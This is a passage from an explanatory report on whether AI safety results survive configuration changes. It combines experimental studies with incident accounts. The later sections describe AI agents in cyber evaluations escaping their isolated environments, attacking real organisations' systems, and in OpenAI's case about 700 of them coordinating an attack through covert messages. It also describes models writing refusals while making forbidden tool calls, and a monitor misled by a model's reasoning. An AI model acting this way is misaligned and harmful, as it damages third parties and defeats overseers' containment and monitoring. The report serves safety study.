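People's response to a near miss depends partly on how it is described. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin asked people how they would prepare for a hurricane. Those told that earlier storms had left their home undamaged were less inclined to protect themselves, but this effect disappeared when the story included a sign of how close the damage had come, such as a tree falling on a neighbour's car. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* reports that people also judged a lucky manager like Chris more critically when they expected to have to justify their assessment to superiors.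 Prompts can therefore correct the bias, at least in experiments where someone has already spotted the near miss and written it into the story.

Accident records suggest this matters outside the laboratory. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley compared US airlines' near misses with their later accidents between 1990 and 2007. Airlines improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without clear warning signs. Unstable approaches that end in normal landings and Texas City's overfilled start-ups both seem more likely to belong to the second kind.

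### Rasmussen's boundary

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered a broader explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's daily work as a point moving within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, its staff have more work than they can bear, or it has an accident. Managers look for savings to avoid bankruptcy, and staff look for easier methods to avoid overload. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the accident boundary. People notice the savings and the lighter workload straight away, but they may not know where the accident boundary is until they cross it.

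Extra layers of protection can make this worse, because weakening one has no visible effect while the others still work. Different people can then weaken them one by one, as in the example of the two rocket waivers.

Texas City fits this account best. The operators overfilled the tower to solve a real problem, nothing bad followed, and the practice became routine. But even there, breaches in "most of 17 start-ups" show only that they were common. To demonstrate drift, the CSB would need to show that breaches became more frequent or more severe over time.

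The figures for unstable approaches have the same limitation. A single estimate of 4% can't show whether pilots are moving towards the boundary, away from it or neither, so it fits a theory of constant carelessness just as well as it fits Rasmussen's theory.

Waymo's school bus violations are a poor example of drift because, by Waymo's account, a single release changed the cars' behaviour on a known date, rather than gradually. Commercial pressure might help explain why Waymo refused to suspend service at school hours, but it doesn't explain the fault. Autopilot isn't a good example of drift either, because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for from the start.

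Austin's bus cameras provide some evidence for another part of Rasmussen's theory, that an organisation can resist drift towards unsafe operation. Before the district installed them in 2024, there were 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year, and the total later fell to a little over 7,000. Cameras that watch every bus should catch more offences, so the real improvement may have been larger. But the district's transport staff don't explain how they arrived at the earlier total.

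The normalization of deviance that Diane Vaughan described at NASA is one way an organisation might move towards the boundary without noticing. Applying either theory before an accident requires regular measurements from ordinary operation. Many airlines already record enough data to calculate the height at which each approach became stable. If that height fell year after year, managers would have evidence of drift even without an accident.

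## Experiments on changing an AI model's configuration

An AI model's operator can rewrite its system prompt, give it a new tool or switch to a cheaper copy in an afternoon. Earlier safety results came from the old configuration, and the persistence premise is the claim that they still hold in the new one. Researchers can test that claim fairly directly by asking the same model the same questions in both configurations and comparing the scores.

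### Six models and three scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, did this with six leading models, in the versions available in February 2026. Each model answered questions directly and through three scaffolds, the software that turns a model's outputs into multi-step work:

- **ReAct:** the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools, for up to five rounds.
- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, which the first copy may then revise once.
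- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers them separately and combines the results.

The questions came from four benchmarks, or standard test sets. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, and a third for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with any opinion the user expresses. The fourth, drawn from XSTest and OR-Bench, has 125 requests that a model should refuse and 375 that only sound dangerous. Gringras put all 2,617 questions to six models in each of four configurations, collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112 of them. Most of the excluded answers came from the wrong version of Gemini.

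Before collecting the data, Gringras registered a rule that results would count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lay between −2 and +2 percentage points.

| Model | Safe answers, asked directly | Change with ReAct | Change with multi-agent | Change with map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy questions) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
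| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All six | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The effects of ReAct and multi-agent were within the bound and statistically significant, so they are probably real but small. The effect of map-reduce was well outside the bound, at about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

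The ReAct result is weak evidence about agents that browse the web or send email. The only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the question's own text, and the models used a tool in only 3,517 of the 14,441 runs with a usable log. In the other three-quarters, the scaffold called the model once, which is much like asking it the question directly.

Claude Opus 4.6 also built most of the test software, which could have favoured it. With Opus excluded, the map-reduce loss was 5.6 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on that model.

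### What the average hides

The multi-agent scaffold passed the two-point test even though it made the models much worse at part of BBQ, a benchmark that describes people in a short passage and asks about them. In half the questions, the passage doesn't give the answer, and the unbiased response is to say so. With the critic, models did this slightly more often (98.6% of the time, up from 96.8%). But when the passage did give the answer, their accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. Gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy offset most of that loss in the average. Only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark met the two-point bound on their own.

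Opposite changes in different models can also cancel out in an average. Under map-reduce, the average share of non-sycophantic answers hardly changed, from 33.8% to 34.2%, but Opus's share fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average can therefore mislead an operator who runs only one of these models.

A single benchmark can also combine two properties, one of which improves while the other gets worse. Map-reduce raised the average score on the XSTest and OR-Bench requests by 8.4 points. A model should answer three-quarters of those requests, so it can score higher by becoming more willing to answer everything. GPT-5.2's rate of needless refusals fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, but Llama 4's refusal rate on unsafe requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%.

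The 7.3-point average drop depends on the weights, as does the p(c)q(c) sum over operating conditions. Here the weights came from the number of questions in each benchmark, and no operator's users will ask questions in that mixture. Someone running a factual question-answering service should worry less about the average than about TruthfulQA, where map-reduce lowered the score by 19.3 points.

### The model or the test?

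Much of the map-reduce loss occurred because the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question, and three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. In a sample of 150 runs, half of the original questions contained options, but almost none of the sub-questions did. The model saw the options again only at the last step, after it had worked out its partial answers.

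Gringras put the options back into the sub-questions and repeated 200 of the questions with five models. Opus had given 189 safe answers when asked directly and 157 under map-reduce, and it gave 186 with the options restored. DeepSeek's count fell from 162 to 101 under map-reduce, then rose to 141 with the options restored. Llama 4's count stayed at 143, 15 below its direct score, so the missing options can't explain the whole decline under map-reduce.

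Question format matters even without a scaffold. In a separate test, models gave non-sycophantic answers to 33.7% of questions in multiple-choice form and 53.3% of the same questions in open-ended form. Scoring may explain part of the gap, because a program matched the multiple-choice answers to a key, while an AI judge assessed the open-ended ones.

The name "map-reduce" also covers different configurations. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek's score fell 28 points with Gringras's version but only four with a version built with LangChain, a common toolkit. In the LangChain version, every step had access to the original question. An engineer who reads only the scaffold's name could easily use the wrong result.

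The wording of a scaffold's internal instructions can matter more than its structure. Gringras compared chains that made the same four calls to a model but varied how insistent the instructions to check for bias were. The mildest version changed BBQ accuracy by less than four points in all six models. The most insistent version lowered it in every model, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral.

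### Rewording the judge's instructions

Scoring open-ended replies requires a judge, usually another AI model with written instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' replies to 400 harmful requests and had one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade them under 12 sets of instructions. All 12 defined harm the same way, but the measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

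Those two extremes also differed in structure, since one told the judge to assess each claim separately and the other asked for an overall verdict. But rewording alone moved DeepSeek's rate from 13.3% to 33.3%. Among other small changes, the higher-rate wording called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of an expert in AI safety assessment.

Suppose a company will release a model only if its harmful-response rate on this test is below 20%. DeepSeek V3 passes by 6.7 points under the mildest judge instructions and fails by 17.5 points under the strictest, although its replies are identical. Such a margin means little unless the company states the exact wording of the judge's instructions and shows how much the rate changes under other reasonable wordings. Human graders could help determine which wording is right, but Zhang had none.

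Some results were more stable. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points, probably because few of its replies were open to dispute. The choice of wording moved the figure by 39.6 points for requests involving copyright, which make up a quarter of the test, but by only 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests. The measurement is therefore steadier for someone concerned mainly with weapons than the headline figure suggests.

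Using the same judge and wording before and after a change removes some of this uncertainty, because a strict judge is strict both times. It doesn't help if the change alters the replies in a way the judge handles badly.

### Fine-tuning on ordinary data

Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of a particular task. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on 14,624 ordinary questions and answers with the safety-related ones removed. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests. In every case, the fine-tuned model fulfilled substantially more of them than the original.

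The researchers repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the model from one run fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests and the model from another fulfilled 82%. The operator of a fine-tuned model therefore can't rely on a test of another model trained in the same way.

Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. Its compliance with unsafe requests rose far less, and on one of the two datasets it fell at first. So most of the loss of safety seems to come from the new content rather than the process of training.

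*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B became less safe even after fine-tuning on harmless tasks involving school maths, sentiment labels or computer code. *DataShield* (2026) suggests a reason, based on the internal activations of Llama3-8B. After harmless fine-tuning, the model could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones but was more inclined to comply. If that is typical, an operator who checks only that a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests will miss this change.

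### Compressed copies

Quantization stores a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) with fewer bits, so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. A 4-bit copy is about a quarter of the original's size. Operators often check that the smaller copy still writes well and assume that it is as safe as the original.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested that assumption on six models with up to about seven billion weights. In nine compressed copies, writing quality held up or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine were made with the 4-bit methods GPTQ and AWQ, including the worst, a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B. In milder formats, from 8 bits down to one common 4-bit format, refusals as counted by an AI judge changed by less than three percentage points.

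Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, asked whether the cause was the specific rounding or just the size of the disturbance. In this pre-registered study of three small models, 8-bit copies had no clear effect on the rate of harmful replies, although the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of individual prompts. At 4 bits the three models behaved differently:

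- Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 6.2 points more often in a stress test that makes refusal harder.
- Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a set of manipulative requests, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at telling them apart.
- Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then added random errors of the same size to the weights, and the effects averaged close to zero. Reversing the real rounding errors reversed the shift. The specific errors evidently matter, so "at least 4 bits" is a poor boundary for an operating envelope. An operator can easily enforce it, but two copies of the model that meet it may behave quite differently.

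The two studies found opposite effects of compression on Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar found that the model's GPTQ and AWQ copies refused 21 to 23 points less often, whereas Kaya found that a 4-bit copy became more cautious. They used different compression methods and requests, so both may be right.

The AI judge was unreliable here as well. Kaya, who did all the human labeling, found a Qwen2.5-3B increase of 19.4 points, with a wide interval of 6.0 to 33.4, compared with the judge's 6.2. In many replies, the model started to comply just before it hit the length limit, and the judge tended not to count those replies as harmful.

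Larger models may be less affected. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models behaved more consistently across compression methods, but calls the overall findings on ordinary quantization inconclusive.

### From chat to tools

A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still carry it out when it has tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in simulated workplaces such as a pharmaceutical company and a law office. In some runs, a model wrote a refusal but made the forbidden tool call anyway. This happened 219 times even with a system prompt telling the model to check that each action was authorised. The design included about 4,500 manipulative requests with that prompt, so if the count covers all of them, the rate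 was about one in 20.

Switching the system prompt from the most cautious wording to the most permissive changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points in the least affected model and 57 in the most affected. Editing a system prompt to make an agent more helpful may therefore have one of the largest effects described in this section.

Cartagena and Teixeira also added software that blocked forbidden calls and found that the models attempted them just as often. An operator who removes the block should therefore expect the forbidden calls to go through.

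In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote chat and tool-use versions of the same harmful requests and gave them to five open models. Between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. Adding safety reminders to a neutral system prompt cut the figure from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

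These figures count only changes for the worse, because they start from requests that the model had refused, so they don't show that tools made every model more dangerous overall. Mistral-7B, for example, failed to refuse 56.5% of harmful requests in chat but made unsafe calls on 35.4% with tools. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, since a model can also do harm in text without calling a tool. Command R looks safe partly because it rarely used its tools. It called one on 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

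The tool versions, unlike the chat versions, named specific tools, so some of the gap may come from the wording rather than the tools themselves. This hardly matters to an operator, because people do phrase requests differently when they talk to an agent.

### Long conversations

None of these experiments measures how refusals hold up over a long conversation with a user. Kadadekar's safety tests each had a single turn, and Kaya stopped most replies after 128 tokens. Gringras collected answers with long contexts but left them out of the main analysis. Cartagena and Teixeira let agents run for up to ten turns but did not compare short runs with long ones, and the turns were mostly exchanges with tools.

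An operator who raises a context limit from 50,000 tokens to 500,000 therefore can't cite any of these results as evidence that the change is safe. It is safer to keep the old limit until someone has tested the new one.

### Which changes call for new tests

| Change | Reasonable starting assumption | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit copy of the same model | Small effect on refusal rates | Researchers tested only small models |
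| Extra reasoning steps with harmless tools | Small effect on average | One property can still change a lot |
| 4-bit copy | Unknown until someone tests that copy | Results differ in size and direction |
| Scaffold that splits or rewrites the question | Large effect | Part of the measured loss may come from the test format |
| New system prompt for an agent | Large effect | Some models are much steadier than others |
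| Fine-tuning, even on harmless data | Less safe | The evidence comes mostly from small, older models |
| Access to tools that can do harm | Chat results don't carry over | The size of the gap varies about fivefold between models |
| Much longer conversations | Unknown | None of these experiments isolates length |

The newest leading models in these experiments date from around February 2026 and have since been replaced. The evidence on fine-tuning and quantization is an even weaker guide to current models, because it comes mostly from models small enough to run on a laptop. The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over, and newer models might be more or less steady. Findings about software and measurement should last longer. For example, a scaffold that drops the answer options will do so for any model, though Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing under map-reduce.

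If Opus and Llama 4 can move in opposite directions on the same questions, a good result for one version of a model is weak evidence about its successor.

Retesting can be expensive. With 500 questions per configuration and a starting score of 90%, Gringras calculated an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 5.8 points. To have the same chance of detecting a drop of two points, from 90% to 88%, an operator would need roughly:

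(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 3,800 questions

Each configuration and each property needs that many questions, though asking both configurations the same questions can reduce the number. Gringras reached two-point precision by pooling four benchmarks and six models, but the pooling also hid the 17-point fall on BBQ's answerable questions. An operator with a smaller budget would do better to test thoroughly, after each change, the one or two properties that the safety argument depends on.

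## Incidents in AI services and AI testing

Operators of live AI services routinely make changes like these, usually without a controlled comparison. A few have published accounts of what went wrong afterwards. In 2026, two companies reported accidents in tests where they had switched off their models' safeguards.

### A workaround that hid a second fault

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and the serving software picks one, usually with some randomness. At a "temperature" setting of zero, the software should always pick the most probable token.

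In December 2024, engineers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, found that their software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero on TPUs, one of the three kinds of chip that run Claude. They added a workaround, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

They later traced the fault to rounding. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler (the program that translates code for the chip) set some steps to run in 32 bits for speed, so steps could disagree about which token was most probable. In a simplified example, the top token has a probability of 0.3015, which the 16-bit format rounds to about 0.3008. If one step records the highest probability as 0.3015 and another keeps only tokens with at least that probability, the top token is dropped because its rounded probability is too low.

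In late August 2025 Anthropic deployed a rewrite that fixed the rounding. (The postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August.) The engineers also removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the root cause.

That exposed a second fault, which the workaround had been hiding. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, but it sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together).

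The fault was hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on two larger models, but couldn't reproduce it on one of them, Sonnet 4.

The assumption that normal operation would not trigger the failure was wrong, because the engineers had found one cause of dropped tokens and treated it as the only one. Anthropic's engineers removed their workaround deliberately and for a sensible reason, whereas NASA's spacecraft lost its timer patch by accident. But a workaround can protect against more than the engineers who wrote it realise, so removing one needs its own tests across the batch sizes and configurations in use.

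During the investigation, the engineers also found that the exact method was no longer prohibitively slow, and they switched to it. Apparently nobody had checked whether the original reason for accepting the approximation still held.

### Requests on the wrong servers

A separate fault began on 5 August 2025, when a routing error sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for contexts of up to a million tokens. This made the answers worse. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they balanced traffic between servers, which unintentionally increased the misrouting. It reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

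In the risk formula, p rose twentyfold, while q may not have changed. The errors also clustered, because a user whose first request went to the wrong server would probably have follow-up requests sent there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

Anthropic didn't know about the routing error, so nobody had justified accepting it. But its test results for Sonnet 4 were useful only under the containment premise that users' requests reached the servers meant for them, and the error sent some requests to other servers.

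Before releasing a change, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, made spot checks and tried the change on a small group. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer may still score well. The faults also affected too few requests in early August to show up clearly in a test score. If a 500-question test had run through the live service then, about four questions would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if Claude had failed all four, the score would have fallen by only 0.8 points, and Gringras calculated that a test of that size can reliably detect only drops of about 5.8 points or more.

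Users noticed, but their complaints were confusing. A third fault was also putting stray Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers, and the rates differed between platforms. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with an ordinary traffic change.

Anthropic responded with more sensitive tests and a plan to run them continuously on the live service. Testing the live service matters most for routing errors, because a test sent directly to a correctly configured server can't detect them. The postmortem describes lower-quality answers rather than dangerous ones, but a fault that weakened refusals in 0.8% of requests would have been just as hard to detect.

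### Retired instructions in Grok

In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. An xAI update to some of the software that feeds text to the model caused this by restoring a set of retired instructions. The update was live for 16 hours from about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

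One of the old instructions told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", as quoted in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. xAI said the update also made Grok draw on X users' posts, even those containing extremist views. The company removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt.

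The instructions xAI had retired were harmless as long as no live software used them. That condition stopped holding when an update reconnected them, much as an alignment routine left over from Ariane 4 became dangerous on Ariane 5. It would have been safer for xAI to delete the instructions when it retired them.

xAI's account may be incomplete. Over the 4 July weekend, a few days before the update, the company had changed Grok's public instructions to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports. Musk's own first explanation was that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts.

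The company also called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", according to Wccftech's *Grok meltdown*. That describes the software change accurately but understates the model's role. When Cartagena and Teixeira changed agents' system prompts, the effect on the most affected model was almost three times as large as on the least affected one. Another model might not have praised extremism when given the same instructions.

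### Long conversations with ChatGPT

A configuration can also change during use, because each message adds text for the model to read. In August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges". OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of someone who mentions suicide. ChatGPT may correctly suggest a crisis line at first, but after many messages it might give an answer that its training should have prevented.

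OpenAI didn't say how many messages were too many, much as the Patriot office's message about "very long run times" gave no number of hours. OpenAI didn't announce a maximum either. ChatGPT already suggested a break during very long sessions, but the user could carry on.

Long conversations were a permitted and ordinary use of the product, so the assumption that normal use would not trigger the failure was false. Short exchanges are more common, but people in distress may be especially likely to talk for hours. The safeguards would then be weakest for some of the people who need them most.

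OpenAI concentrated on improving the model's behaviour. In September it said it would send sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer, and add parental controls within a month (OpenAI, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). It later estimated that, after an update, GPT-5 gave 65% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in difficult mental-health conversations (OpenAI, *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*). It also claimed more than 95% reliability in longer and harder conversations (The Decoder, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*).

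A more recent feature gives the model a summary of earlier warning signs. OpenAI reports that, with this summary, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases about harming others and 39% in cases about suicide and self-harm. These gains are substantial, but the percentages don't show how many unsafe answers remain. At 95% reliability, the model could still fail in almost one hard case in 20. OpenAI calls detecting risk that emerges over time a "difficult, long-term challenge".

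### Tests with the safeguards off

Before AI companies decide how to release a new model, they test whether it could carry out a cyberattack. Refusals and filters would hide what the model can do, so testers remove the filters that protect the public version. They accept dangerous behaviour because they believe the test environment is isolated.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the justification: "That is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." A connection to real systems would trigger the failure, so the boundary is a rule that the test doesn't include one. Isolation provides the containment and has to keep working as the models and the test software change.

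Anthropic started checking its own tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed an accident. The company searched 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests, had left the models connected to the internet without either company knowing.

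The premise that the environment was sealed proved false, and nobody had adequately checked it. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real organisation's data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

Anthropic later corrected its account. Its first search had missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and other kinds of test, and found nothing else as serious.

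Anthropic also withdrew its July explanation that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. The later assessment attributes the attacks to biased reasoning and recklessness, because the models had dismissed considerable evidence that the systems were real. When researchers reran parts of one test with clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

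The correction affects the remedy, because accurate instructions and a sealed environment might have been enough if the models had simply been misinformed. A reckless model could also be dangerous in an environment that has to stay connected. In a separate test reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions there, so better isolation was not the missing safeguard.

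Anthropic now considers the behaviour "unlikely to arise in ordinary use", where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This new operational-envelope justification has some support, since Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. But one type of monitor isn't fully independent of the model because it relies on the model's own account of events, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

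### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In a larger accident, between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had "tested and validated" the test's isolated environment, but the isolation failed.

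One warning had come in late May, when an internal team saw an agent with forbidden internet access. After a security alert on 27 June, the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of a supporting service, so they closed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt the service. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

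Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on these signs. People may have found the earlier breaches reassuring because they ended without obvious harm. OpenAI also gives a simpler explanation, saying that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand the significance of what the agents had been doing, although another team had seen some of it in May.

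Containment failed here too, and persistence probably did as well. OpenAI's technical report describes the controls as based on the company's understanding of the threat at the time, and the models had since become more capable. An unchanged environment that contained an earlier model may not contain its successor. The agents were also searching for a way out, unlike the liquid in the Texas City tower, so a small flaw that might have gone unnoticed for years was much more likely to matter.

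The number of agents made this worse. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Once agents can share discoveries, one agent's success can help hundreds of others escape, so their chances of escaping are no longer independent.

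The test itself encouraged them to look further afield. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Per task, that is about 47 times as much discussion as for the others:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

### What the companies changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Both companies paused some testing and training while they added more layers.

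| Problem | Anthropic's response | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Weak isolation | Stronger isolation for high-risk internal tests; no internet access by default for outside testers | Fewer outside connections; two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk work |
| Nobody knows whether the isolation still works | A check before every evaluation, after supervised attempts to escape | Automated tests of the boundaries, which it is still expanding |
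| Slow detection | Software that blocks a suspected escape, ends the task and alerts a person | Monitoring of models' reasoning, with staff on call around the clock |
| Tasks with no solution | Testers confirm that a solution exists | Training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely |

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI's staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default from June, when the staff on duty let the test continue.

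Anthropic also now advises testers to write instructions such as "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the latter is a claim about the environment and may be false. The new wording is still only a written procedure, but a configuration mistake no longer makes it untrue.

Some of the changes are meant to keep guarantees valid over time. OpenAI warns in its technical report that "it is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once", because several unrelated changes can combine to open a gap. Anthropic's check before every evaluation follows the same reasoning. Formal reassessment rules should set out how an operator decides which changes reopen a safety argument.

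OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the test more than a hundredfold. It also says that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But its researchers had improved the monitor using what they learned from this incident, so it may do less well on an unfamiliar one.

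An operator who counts a filter as protection also needs to know which traffic passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in which filters meant to block help with biological weapons didn't cover contractors' conversations. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026.

### How far to trust the reports

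Most of these accounts come from the companies involved, but METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI chose which dates they would examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit excluded the earlier training incidents and the later damage to OpenAI's own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period they examined as 7 to 13 July. The investigators say it began on 26 June, though nearly all the transcripts they read came from July.

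Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they called "often-unreliable". METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The investigators say that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their drafting decisions. They stand by their conclusions and say that they noted anything important that OpenAI removed.

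One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that investigators should have the kind of access and editorial independence that the NTSB has after a transport accident. METR has also called for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether planned fixes would address them. Such investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

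Early accounts can also be wrong or incomplete, even when a company is trying to be open. Anthropic replaced its explanation of Claude's behaviour within weeks. OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach in a post on 21 July and added to it twice by the end of August.

The published cases are also a selected sample. Anthropic looked for incidents only after a competitor had disclosed one. By then, about three months had passed since the earliest of the first three incidents it found. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to the company that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. A company that never searches its records will have nothing to report, so the number of incidents a company makes public may depend more on how hard it looked than on how dangerous its tests were.

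Few of the reports give enough data to calculate a useful failure rate. Anthropic's routing figures are an exception, because they give the share of requests affected. In July, Anthropic reviewed its past tests and found six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But the safety argument depends on how often Claude attacked something real in runs with an open internet connection, and Anthropic doesn't say how many runs had one. If only 600 did, the rate would be one in 100.

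## Safety cases for AI models and rules for reassessing them after a change

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a system card that describes the model's tests and explains why the company considers the release safe. Some cards report bad behaviour that the company accepted because it appeared only under certain conditions. These passages are short operational-envelope justifications, although the companies don't call them that. A few developers have also written longer arguments, called safety cases, which set out claims about a system and the evidence for each one.

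### What system cards accept

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 behaved better than its predecessor on most measures, with "a few minor regressions in prefill and harmful-system-prompt susceptibility". Prefill means someone else writes the opening words of the model's answer, such as "Certainly, the steps are", and the model continues from there. A harmful system prompt tells the model to misbehave.

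Someone typing into a chat window normally can't write the system prompt or prefill the model's answer, so for that person the trigger lies outside normal use. But a programmer who builds a product on the model writes its system prompt, and the Grok incident showed that a company can put bad instructions there by accident. Whether the weakness falls within the operating envelope therefore depends on the customer. A customer can keep it outside the envelope by keeping the system prompt fixed and having software reject prefilled answers. System prompts and prefilled answers both pass through the company's servers, so they are also easy to monitor.

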